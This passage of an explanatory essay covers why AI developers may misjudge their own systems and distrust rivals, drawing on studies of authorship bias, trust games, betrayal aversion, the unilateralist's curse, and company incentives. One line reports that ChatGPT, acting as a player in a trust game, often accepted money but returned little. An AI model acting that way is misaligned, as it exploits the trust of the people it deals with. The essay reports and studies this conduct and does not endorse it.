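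They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the tool is equally likely to flag people in either group, and a higher ratio means it separates the groups better. In the main analysis, a tool flagged anyone it rated as moderate or high risk.

The ratio was 6.22 in studies with a designer among the authors and 3.08 in independent ones. These invented figures produce similar ratios:

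| Who runs the study | 100 people who later offend | 100 people who do not | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | 86 flagged, 14 missed | 50 flagged, 50 not flagged | (86/14) / (50/50) = 6.1 |
| Outsiders | 75 flagged, 25 missed | 50 flagged, 50 not flagged | (75/25) / (50/50) = 3.0 |

In this example, doubling the ratio raises the number of offenders the tool catches from 75 to 86 in every 100, with the same number of false alarms. The difference matters because a parole board that relied on the designers' figures would expect the tool to miss 14 offenders in every 100 when it actually misses 25.

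The effect is less certain than the two ratios make it look. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' studies. Singh and colleagues found no clear authorship effect when they counted people as flagged only if they were rated high risk. The effect was also unclear when they counted a tool's translators as designers, which gave ratios of 4.45 and 3.04. It was clear in journal articles but not in theses, reports and conference papers. This could mean that designers don't publish disappointing results, but only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals.

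The designers and the outsiders also studied different tools. The Psychopathy Checklist and the Level of Service Inventory accounted for 32 of the 92 independent samples and none of the designers' samples. The checklist was originally designed to measure personality, not to predict violence, so it may have lowered the independent average. Singh and colleagues had too few designers' studies to compare the results for each tool.

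Earlier reviews disagreed about whether the effect exists. According to Singh and colleagues, Blair and colleagues reviewed three of the tools and found that scores correlated with later offending at 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. Harris, Rice and Quinsey then re-examined two of those tools, including unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples, and found similar accuracy whoever ran the study. A master's thesis by Guy also found no difference. But Harris, Rice and Quinsey had helped create both of the tools they reviewed, and designers of other tools supervised Guy's thesis. The bias they were testing for could have affected their own reviews, although these ties don't prove their findings wrong.

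Even a real authorship effect needn't involve dishonesty. Designers know their tool well, so they may give its users better training and make sure they follow the instructions. They may also test it on the kinds of people they designed it for. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between raters explained the gap, but many studies didn't report these details. None of the 25 studies co-written by a designer or translator declared this as a conflict of interest, even though six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose such conflicts.

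If the innocent explanation is right, developers may be the wrong people to test the safety of their own models. Their familiarity with a model helps them find out how well it can perform, because they know how to get good work from it, but safety tests need to find out how badly it can behave, including with users who ignore the instructions or try to misuse it.

### New testers and new data

A tool can also perform worse in an outsider's test because the outsider uses new data. Developers fit a model to one set of cases, and it may pick up patterns that don't exist elsewhere. Its accuracy would then fall in a new hospital or prison even if the developer ran the test. The authorship effect is any further difference that depends on who does the testing.

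Suppose a developer reports that a medical model is 85% accurate at the hospital where it was built. At a new hospital, the developer measures 77%, while outsiders testing the model there on similar patients measure 73%. The drop from 85% to 77% is the ordinary drop on new data, and only the four-point gap between the developer's result and the outsiders' could be an authorship effect. Singh and colleagues excluded studies that used the data from which designers had built their tools, so their comparison mostly avoids confusing the two.

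Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured how often the model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. The model did so 63% of the time, compared with the 76–83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alert level the study examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

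Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then, so Epic's figures probably gave many of them too much confidence. But the gap doesn't show how biased Epic was, because the Michigan researchers studied different patients and defined sepsis differently. To measure the authorship effect alone, Epic and the researchers would have had to test the same model on comparable patients, using the same definition of sepsis.

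AI companies could separate the two problems fairly easily. A company and an outside group could agree in advance on what counts as dangerous behaviour, then each test the same version of a model on new tasks. If both found more problems than the company's original tests had, those tests were probably too narrow or too familiar to the model. If only the outside group found more, the company's way of testing would be the more likely cause. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators employee-like access would make this comparison possible if the evaluators could choose their own tests and publish the results.

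### Testing AI developers directly

None of these experiments asked people to judge a frontier AI model they had helped train. The origami makers were beginners who had spent a few minutes on their work, while AI engineers are experts who have spent years studying how their systems fail. Expertise might protect them from creator bias, but the designers of violence risk assessment tools were also experts, and they still seem to have reported better results than outsiders did.

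A direct experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Engineers from several companies could read records of AI agents at work and rate how dangerous each agent's behaviour was. The researchers would randomly label each record with the name of the engineer's own company, a rival's name or no name, and explain this afterwards. If engineers rated the same behaviour as less dangerous when it carried their own company's name, that would be good evidence of creator bias, or at least of loyalty to an employer. Comparing engineers who had trained the model with colleagues who hadn't would help to separate the two.

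The engineers could also predict how often their own model and a rival's would fail a new set of safety tests. Comparing those predictions with the results would show whether they overrate their own system, underrate the rival's, or simply know more about one than the other.

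## Why do people distrust rivals, and does a machine escape that distrust?

People tend to think strangers are less honest than they are, partly because someone who refuses to trust a stranger rarely finds out that the trust would have been justified. This could make AI builders too suspicious of their rivals. Machines seem to escape some of that suspicion, but they often don't when they act for somebody else.

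### Trusting a stranger with ten dollars

Economists study trust with the *trust game*, which two strangers play anonymously for real money. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe a typical version in *Trust as a personal resource*. The first player receives $10 and can keep it or send it to the second. If she sends it, the experimenter increases it to $40, and the second player either splits the money evenly or keeps it all. A first player who expects the second to be selfish keeps her $10, which leaves both worse off than if she had sent it and he had split the $40.

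About 75% of second players share, but people guess a figure 20 to 30 percentage points lower. At the true rate, sending the money earns $15 on average. A player who puts the rate at 50% expects to earn $10, the same as from keeping the money, and so sees no financial gain from trusting. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that senior managers of an international bank made the same mistake in all 51 seminars held for them, underestimating trustworthiness by at least 15% each time.

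### What distrustful people never find out

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning attribute distrust to lopsided feedback. If you trust someone who then cheats you, you find out and probably remember it, but if you refuse to trust someone who would have treated you fairly, you usually don't find out.

*Why So Cynical?* (2010) tested this explanation. Participants watched 56 short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one in a trust game. One group never learned how the people in the videos had behaved. Another learned this only about the people they had trusted, as in ordinary life, and a third learned it about everyone. All three groups began by underestimating how many people were trustworthy, and paying them for accurate estimates didn't help. By the end, the group that received feedback on everyone was less cynical than the other two. Fetchenhauer and colleagues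 later wrote that the bias had vanished in that group.

Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because partial feedback should have taught people something. Suppose 75 of 100 people are trustworthy, and you trust 40 of the 100 roughly at random. About 30 of them will share, so you will see a 75% success rate. You will stay cynical only if you ignore that record or assume the worst about the 60 people you turned away. If you assume all 60 would have cheated you, your estimate falls to 30%. The experiment also doesn't explain why participants were cynical before they saw the first video.

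An AI company that rejects an agreement with a competitor is in a similar position, since it never learns whether the competitor would have kept its word. But it can learn from tests of its own AI whether or not it trusts the system. Experience can therefore correct a builder's opinion of today's models while leaving its opinion of rivals unchanged. The gap in trust will widen if the models do better than the builder expected and narrow if they do worse. Outside audits could provide some of the missing feedback on rivals.

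### How many people cheat?

People also underestimate others' honesty outside trust games. *Beliefs versus Reality* (Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad, 2026) combined 31 comparisons from 11 experiments in which people could lie anonymously for a small bonus. Across 8,126 responses, participants overestimated the share of others who would lie by 13.6 percentage points on average. About 64% guessed at least five points too high, while 25% guessed too low. Participants overestimated dishonesty whether or not they had lied themselves.

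Most of the experiments used a game in which participants silently guessed a number, watched a die roll and reported whether they had guessed correctly. The researchers couldn't tell whether a particular person lied, but they could estimate how many people did. If 600 people play with a six-sided die, about 100 should guess correctly. If 250 claim they did, about 150 of the 500 who guessed wrong lied, or 30%.

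*New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) reports that about 30% of participants cheated. When the researchers asked 285 professional managers to estimate that share, they guessed 55%. Managers who were more pessimistic about others' honesty also favoured more surveillance and stricter rules. In a further experiment with 741 managers, those who learned the true figures became less keen on such measures. The participants were all in the United States and joined online, so the size of the error might differ elsewhere.

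A 14-point error could change a builder's decision. In the earlier example of a builder and one rival, building was the safer choice unless the rival was more than 69% likely to pause. If the true chance were 74%, a builder who estimated it at 60% would build when pausing was safer. But lying about a die is very different from breaking a pact on AI, and nobody has measured the error for promises of that kind.

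How researchers ask the question may also matter. Molnar and Heintz found that people overestimated others' selfishness when asked about it directly, but allowed for some willingness to make sacrifices when predicting what others would do. So when AI leaders told Harari that the most ruthless would win, they might have been more cynical than they are when they plan.

### The extra cost of betrayal

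A person might judge a stranger's honesty correctly and still refuse to trust him, because being cheated feels worse than being unlucky. Economists call this *betrayal aversion*. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) measured it in *Trust, risk and betrayal* by asking people how good the odds would have to be before they took a risk.

Each participant could take $10 for certain or take a risk that would leave them with either $15 or $8. In one version a lottery decided the outcome. In another, a second person decided, and that person would get $15 for being fair and $22 for being selfish. Participants stated the lowest chance of a good outcome that they would accept. If only money matters, the lowest acceptable chance *p* is the one at which the risk is worth the same as the safe $10:

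15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 2/7, or about 29%

On average, participants required a 37% chance of a good outcome when a lottery decided and 54% when a person did. In a third version, a lottery decided but another person still received the second share, and participants required 32%. Since the other person could get more in that version too, participants seemed to mind that person choosing the outcome rather than getting more.

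The formula also gives a rough estimate of how bad betrayal feels. For someone who otherwise values money at face value, a threshold of 54% makes sense if being cheated and left with $8 feels like being left with about $4. But the experiment was small, with 25 to 31 decision-makers in each version, and they did not know the real odds when they answered. Caution was sensible, since only nine of the 31 people who could betray their partner chose to be fair.

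*Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found the same pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. In *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a series of gambles. In some, losing meant that a partner took half their stake, while in others they simply lost it. People took the risk less often when a partner was involved.

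In other experiments, by contrast, people took more risks on a stranger than on a lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told 75 students the exact odds and let them risk $5 to win $10, once on a stranger and once on a lottery. When the chance of success was 46%, for an average return of $4.60, 54% trusted the stranger but only 29% bet on the lottery. At 80%, there was no significant difference. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, repeated the comparison with 841 people and several sets of payoffs. They found no betrayal aversion, and people again took more risks on a person than on a lottery.

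Polipciuc (2022) reviewed this dispute in *Group identity and betrayal* and noticed that most studies found no significant role for betrayal aversion if they told participants the odds and kept them equal for people and lotteries. In the original design, participants had to imagine the odds and may have imagined worse ones for people. Some of what looked like a dislike of betrayal might therefore be pessimism about strangers or discomfort with unknown odds.

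Fetchenhauer and Dunning argue instead that people dislike being betrayed but dislike openly insulting someone even more. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people to set terms in advance for trusting an unspecified partner, while Fetchenhauer and Dunning's students had to accept or reject a particular person. In another of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiments, over 60% of participants sent money when they already had a partner, but about 35% did when they would get a partner only if they sent it. *Why People Trust* makes the related argument that people trust strangers out of a sense of social obligation, even when they expect to lose.

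AI leaders deciding whether to cooperate are mostly setting terms in advance, and few seem worried about insulting a competitor. Musk's emails about DeepMind show little sign of a sense of obligation. If betrayal aversion exists, it should therefore show up in their situation.

Betrayal aversion may not be any stronger towards rivals, though. Polipciuc ran two experiments with students whose university had randomly assigned them to social groups. In the first, about a month after the groups formed, participants were equally betrayal-averse towards members of their own group and of other groups. Seven months later, they showed no betrayal aversion towards either. An earlier study by Bacine and Eckel did find more betrayal aversion towards an *out-group* (people whom someone sees as outside their own group), but Polipciuc points out that its design couldn't separate a dislike of betrayal from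 different expectations about how the two groups would behave.

### Can a machine betray you?

If betrayal hurts because somebody chose to take advantage of you, a machine without intentions shouldn't cause the same hurt. Polipciuc cites some supporting evidence from Butler and Miller, who found that betrayal aversion disappeared, or even reversed, when people knew their partner was unaware of the consequences of his choices.

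*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) describes a trust game in which people played with either a human or a machine that made each choice as often as humans did. Participants trusted the human less, even after the researchers accounted for participants' expectations and attitudes to unknown odds. Facial-analysis software also detected more anger towards human partners while participants were deciding. *Trust Games and Beyond* reports a similar study by Aimone and colleagues, in which people took the risk 63% of the time when a computer made the choice and 49% when a person did. Men accounted for most of that difference.

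*Till Tech Do Us Part* found the same result in an experimental market for financial advice. Participants could delegate to a human or an algorithmic adviser, and the risk of betrayal was the same with both. Betrayal aversion made them less willing to use the human, which cost them 20% of their later earnings. They showed no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm.

These experiments suggest how a builder could trust its AI more than a rival it considers equally reliable. Suppose the builder requires at least a 37% chance of good behavior from an AI but 54% from a person, the two averages from Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study. If it thinks each has a 45% chance of behaving well, it will accept the AI and reject the rival. That preference is reasonable when only small sums of money are at stake, because the hurt of being cheated matters too. In a catastrophe, the builder's hurt feelings would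 be a trivial part of the harm and shouldn't affect the decision.

The builder's AI might not keep this advantage. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* explains that some researchers think betrayal doesn't require human intentions. The idea came partly from consumer research on products such as airbags, which people expect to prevent harm, not cause it. People who relied on an AI because its makers called it safe might well feel betrayed if it harmed them. The more a system seems to have its own goals, as Harari thinks AI does, the less it resembles the machines in these games.

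### AI against the other side

The experiments above compare machines with strangers, but *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* compares AI with people from an opposing political party, which is closer to rivalry. In a survey of 1,054 American adults, participants preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In a second study, 284 people could earn money by checking political facts with help from a source. They preferred AI to a source from the other party (d = 0.470) and, more weakly, to one from their own (d = 0.230), although they considered all the sources equally competent.

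A third study, with 277 people, replaced politics with sorting shapes. Participants still preferred AI to the other party's supporters (d = 0.191), even though party had nothing to do with the task, but they no longer preferred it to supporters of their own party. AI seems to have had two advantages in the political task, not being an opponent and appearing neutral, and only the first remained when neutrality no longer mattered. That advantage was small, since a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than one to an opponent only about 55% of the time.

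The researchers also modelled how participants decided. People built up a case against partisan sources while deciding, rather than starting out biased against them. If builders do the same, a leader who thinks longer about a rival may find more reasons to distrust it.

However, in six preregistered experiments with 6,728 people in the United States, Spain and Poland, participants generally saw humans as more just than AI at moderating, writing and recommending content online, except when recommending news. They were also no more open to political information they disagreed with when they thought it came from AI. The experiments appeared in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed. They come closer to Harari's question about superintelligence because participants were judging how a moderator uses power over people, not only how well it checks facts.

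A builder's AI isn't neutral between the builder and its rivals, because the builder trained it and would use it to win. Neutrality makes AI attractive in a political dispute, but it can't explain why a company would trust its own system. The company could still trust that system simply because it isn't an opponent. That reason wouldn't apply to a rival's AI, which isn't neutral either.

### ChatGPT as a partner and as a stand-in

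In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI acts for someone. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five economic games, including the trust game, and the rest tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In each interaction, ChatGPT could make the decision for one of the two players. Both players still received the money, so anyone who cheated the AI cheated the person it was acting for.

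People trusted a partner's AI less than the partner. In the trust game, 74% sent money when a human would decide how much to return, and 62% did when ChatGPT would decide. They also cooperated less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma (49% compared with 56%). Having used ChatGPT before made no significant difference. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had already found in nine experiments that people cooperate less with AI than with other people (*Algorithm exploitation*).

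Some of this distrust was accurate. In the trust game, ChatGPT often sent money but returned little when others trusted it. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so people who refused to cooperate were exploiting it, knowingly or not.

Participants' expectations may explain why this differs from the experiments in which people preferred to trust a machine. Delle Foglie and colleagues' machine copied human behaviour, and their participants didn't expect it to act differently from a person. Dvorak and colleagues' participants had to guess how ChatGPT would behave, and rated it as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. So people might not feel the same anger about betrayal by a machine, but still distrust it because they expect it to behave worse than a person.

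The same participants were fairly willing to let ChatGPT decide for them, delegating 38% of their decisions when their partner could tell and 41% when the partner couldn't. For the decision whether to trust someone with money, the figures were 51% and 55%. Participants seemed to treat their own AI differently from other people's, since they used it themselves but trusted their partners less for using it. A builder who trusts its own AI and fears a rival's would fit this pattern well.

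The pattern has other possible causes. People who delegated a decision didn't have to justify it in writing, so some may have delegated to save effort, and others to avoid blame for a selfish choice. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) also notes that people can delegate to shift responsibility. Participants also kept about 60% of the decisions for themselves.

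Even if people do trust their own AI more than a partner's, this may not be a bias. Someone who believes that an AI serves whoever uses it should be happy to use one and wary of a partner who does. Using an AI requires trusting it to serve you, whereas dealing with a partner who uses one requires trusting it to be fair to you. To show that people favour their own AI, researchers would have to give both AIs the same job and hold their behaviour constant.

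Dvorak and colleagues tested one way of making the AI feel more like one's own. Half the participants answered seven either-or questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then imitated someone with those preferences. This group delegated 39% of their decisions, compared with 40% among people with the standard version. The result is weak evidence against the idea that a sense of ownership drives delegation, because answering seven questions creates much less of a bond than training a model for years, and participants doubted that a personalised AI represented its user well.

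### Rivals with something to gain

In most of these experiments, the other person was a stranger with no known history, and only a few dollars were at stake. AI companies compete for customers, staff and chips, and some of their leaders think they are competing for control of the world. Rival companies therefore have stronger reasons to cheat than the people in these experiments did.

Trustworthiness also varies widely with the situation, even among strangers. About 75% of people shared across many trust games, compared with 62% in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment and only 29% in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. A player who expected 45% would be far too cynical in the first case and too trusting in the last. A builder therefore can't use the average error to work out how much to adjust its opinion of a particular competitor.

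Negotiations are a better comparison, because the two sides want different things and can gain by deceiving each other. Garber-Lachish, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Honesty is Such a Lonely Word*, found that people underestimate honesty there too, because they overestimate how much greed motivates other negotiators and underestimate their moral concerns. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) describes the same gap in bargaining over how to divide a fixed amount. People can also be too naive in competition. *Naïveté and Cynicism in Negotiations and Other Competitive Contexts* reviews many cases in which people did badly because they forgot to consider the other side's self-interest.

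AI leaders also know far more about one another than players in a trust game, who have to guess about an average stranger. OpenAI's founders had met the people they feared and had worked closely with some of them, though they could still have misjudged them. Even an accurate estimate of how trustworthy rivals are might not justify trusting them. A 75% chance that a rival will keep an agreement is good enough to risk $10, but it may be far too low when the agreement is about superintelligence.

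But exaggerated distrust can also do harm, as enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. People who feel distrusted may also see no reason to be fair. Fetchenhauer and colleagues recommend being generally willing to trust while watching for signs that someone doesn't deserve it. Competing companies could do this more easily than the players in most of these games, because they deal with each other repeatedly. They could begin with an agreement that would do little harm if a rival broke it, such as exchanging the results of one safety test, and learn something about the rival that they wouldn't learn by refusing.

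## How do selection, money and secrecy inside AI companies affect trust?

Even if every AI company judges risk without bias, the first to act will probably be too confident, because companies that see more danger hold back. Selection also affects who works at a company and whose views prevail there. Secrecy, money and habit can distort the judgement even of people who started with accurate views.

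### The most confident company acts first

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which each person can take an action that affects everyone. All want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they estimate that it would help. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the action happens if even one person takes it, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate. This problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

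Suppose five companies estimate the risk that a new kind of AI will cause a disaster. The true risk is 15%, and their estimates vary around it with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of five such estimates is typically 1.163 standard deviations below the true risk, which is 15 − (1.163 × 5), or about 9%. If the most confident company acts first, it will typically have underestimated the risk, even though the companies' estimates are right on average.

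If each of the five companies would go ahead at any estimate below 10%, any one of them would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. For example, the company that sees the least danger in continuing AI development can end a pause for everyone.

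They also give an example from 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he thought he had overestimated the German threat and trusted his own side too much, underestimating the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

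Sharing information can remove most of the curse. If the five companies pooled their estimates and acted on the average, that average would have a standard deviation of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, and they would wrongly go ahead only about 1% of the time. With a majority vote, they would do so about 3% of the time. A company that can't communicate with the others can still ask how dangerous the AI would be if the company's own estimate were the lowest. To bring the chance that any of the five goes ahead back down to 16%, each would have to go ahead only if its estimate was below about 6%.

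These gains depend on the companies making independent errors. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, their estimates will be close together and wrong in the same direction, so averaging won't help much. Companies might also do better to share evidence about danger than about progress, because in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes disaster more likely.

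*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman want AI companies to jointly cap how intelligent their systems can be, and to raise the cap only once the necessary safeguards are in place. This could work like a vote if the companies judged the safeguards together, but if each judged its own, the most confident company would still be the first to build smarter systems.

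In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975. AI companies would lose far more money by pausing than the microbiologists did.

Some writers doubt that the unilateralist's curse needs a cure. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses Bostrom and colleagues' concession that a rule of conformity might not have improved history, since dissidents and mavericks achieved much that most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every group, since sensible people can allow for it. But an AI company can easily explain away its unusually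 low estimate of risk by crediting its own safeguards. The original model leaves out this excuse because it assumes that the action is equally good or bad whoever takes it.

A company can become too confident in its safeguards just by choosing them carefully. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that people who pick the option they think most likely to succeed tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated. If two companies choose different safety methods this way, each will tend to think the other chose worse. Brockman's belief in 2018 that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety could have arisen this way, without any vanity.

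### Who joins and who leaves

Worried people may refuse to work for an AI company or quit, which leaves their more confident colleagues in charge. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees think its plans are too dangerous, and each year 20% of these worried employees leave, compared with 10% of the others. If the company hires nobody, the worried share falls from 40% to 32% after three years, even though no one has changed their mind.

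Hiring can strengthen the effect. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, argues that firms often develop shared beliefs unintentionally, as managers choose staff, staff choose employers, and everyone learns from the same experience. In his model, agreement is strongest among the most important employees and survives turnover. If AI companies fit the model, the people who decide whether to release a system will hear less disagreement from each other than they would from other employees.

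Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology, as Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Some of the former employees she spoke to also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. The split took some of the most worried people out of OpenAI and added another competitor to the industry.

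Worried employees have since left Anthropic too. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after three years of AI research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon says in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that OpenAI's staff haven't fully absorbed what is at stake. He thinks Anthropic's staff do understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

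*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies had already seen high-profile resignations over safety, and that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A resignation can therefore inform the public while removing a critic from the company. But a few famous cases can't show how much the workforce has changed, since reporters rarely cover worried people who never apply or confident people who leave for better pay.

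Selection also works in the other direction, because some people join AI companies to make AI safer. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon joined because of the company's reputation for safety. After he resigned, two senior colleagues publicly agreed with some of his warnings but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

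Employees like these can test models and argue against a release from the inside. But people who join the company they consider safest will probably worry more about AI than the public does and have more confidence in their employer than other experts do. Leaders' public statements express the same worry and confidence. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

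As an AI company grows, the people who joined because of safety may lose influence. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and some of Nolan's sources said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A safety team is a stronger check on the company if it can block a release than if it can only advise.

### What rivals can't see

In November 2026 an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. Altman said he didn't know and that "they also don't really know what we're doing", and he called the result a race "in the fog of war" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

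Secrecy hides restraint especially well, because a cancelled launch usually leaves no public trace. Suppose two equally careful companies each cancel three risky launches in a year and go ahead with one that goes badly. Each knows about its own cancellations and why its bad launch seemed reasonable at the time, but sees only the other's bad launch. Each could conclude that it is the careful one. A perfectly rational company would allow for restraint it can't see, but it would have to guess how much there was.

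Secrecy also hides failed tests and near misses, so more information would not always increase trust between builders. Some would learn that a competitor was worse than they had thought.

People also judge themselves by their thoughts and intentions but others by their visible behaviour, according to Pronin's research review, *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others*. In one set of studies, participants were too optimistic about how soon they would finish their own work, though not about others', because they focused on how hard they meant to work instead of on their past record. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) likewise found that people give their current intentions too much weight when they predict their own behaviour.

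A company's leaders may sincerely intend to stop if their AI becomes dangerous, but overestimate the chance that they will. When the time came, they would face pressure to continue from investors, customers and perhaps a rival only weeks behind. They can clearly see the same pressures on their competitor, but have no direct knowledge of its leaders' good intentions.

Pronin also writes that people tend to see bias in others while denying it in themselves. *Bias in bias recognition* examines this tendency by asking participants to predict how they and others would react in given situations. Imagining the other side's point of view doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment Pronin cites, when participants in a conflict over scarce resources had to consider their adversaries' perspective, they expected more self-interest from them and then behaved more selfishly themselves. None of these participants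 ran AI companies, but executives have fewer chances than most people to learn what their opponents are thinking.

Outside audits could narrow the gap. Illinois passed the first state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits will change how much companies trust each other only if rivals can learn the results and believe the auditor. Auditors can also check what a company has done more easily than what it would do with a superintelligent system.

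### Money

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Its roughly 5,300 employees then held about $232 billion of stock, an average of $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). At least 400 early employees had $100 million or more, and each of the seven founders held about $19.9 billion.

If delaying a dangerous model cut the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose $2.2 million on paper and each founder about $1 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would reduce a founder's personal loss to about $200 million. The pledge weakens the financial motive to avoid a delay, but a founder who wants to fund good causes may still want the shares to rise.

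*Motivated reasoning*, in which people judge evidence more favourably when it supports what they want to believe, is a more plausible danger than employees knowingly risking human extinction for a higher share price. Few people would do that, and a rich employee has as much reason to stay alive as anyone. In *Modelos económicos del optimismo*, Caballero and López-Pérez found abundant evidence that preferences shape beliefs, but mixed evidence for particular economic models of how this happens.

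Motivated reasoning can subtly influence which results researchers check twice. Suppose a safety test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If researchers accept its first result, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing. If they repeat the test only when the result is alarming, and accept a pass on the second attempt, the chance rises to 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.10), or 19%. This can happen without anyone lying, because each repeat might seem like ordinary scientific care.

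Money can also make distrust of rivals more convenient. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Both motives favour continuing to build, so outsiders, and perhaps the people involved, can't easily tell which one drives the decision.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR, in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that investors would have reason to press Anthropic if its safety decisions hurt the share price. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives some protection because it can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But Anthropic's seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them. Tallarita worries that founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Amodei said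 on the day of the sale that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

Anthropic has other counterweights. It warned investors in its prospectus that its safeguards might fail, and The State of AI points out that such warnings are legal statements for which a company can be liable. This encourages frankness about possible dangers, though listing them doesn't show how likely managers think they are. The company also asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, as Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026), though most applicants can probably guess the right answer.

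Hubinger and Marks gave their warnings about two months before the sale, when silence might have seemed more profitable, so large financial stakes don't keep everyone quiet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An anonymous survey could now provide a better test by tracking whether employees' estimates of risk change as they sell.

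### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase *normalization of deviance* for how people in an organisation come to accept a departure from its standards because nothing terrible has happened so far. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets.

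The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also found that the criteria in flight reviews often became gradually less strict. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings before the accident, and Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts his view that officials had "fooled themselves" by finding this reassuring.

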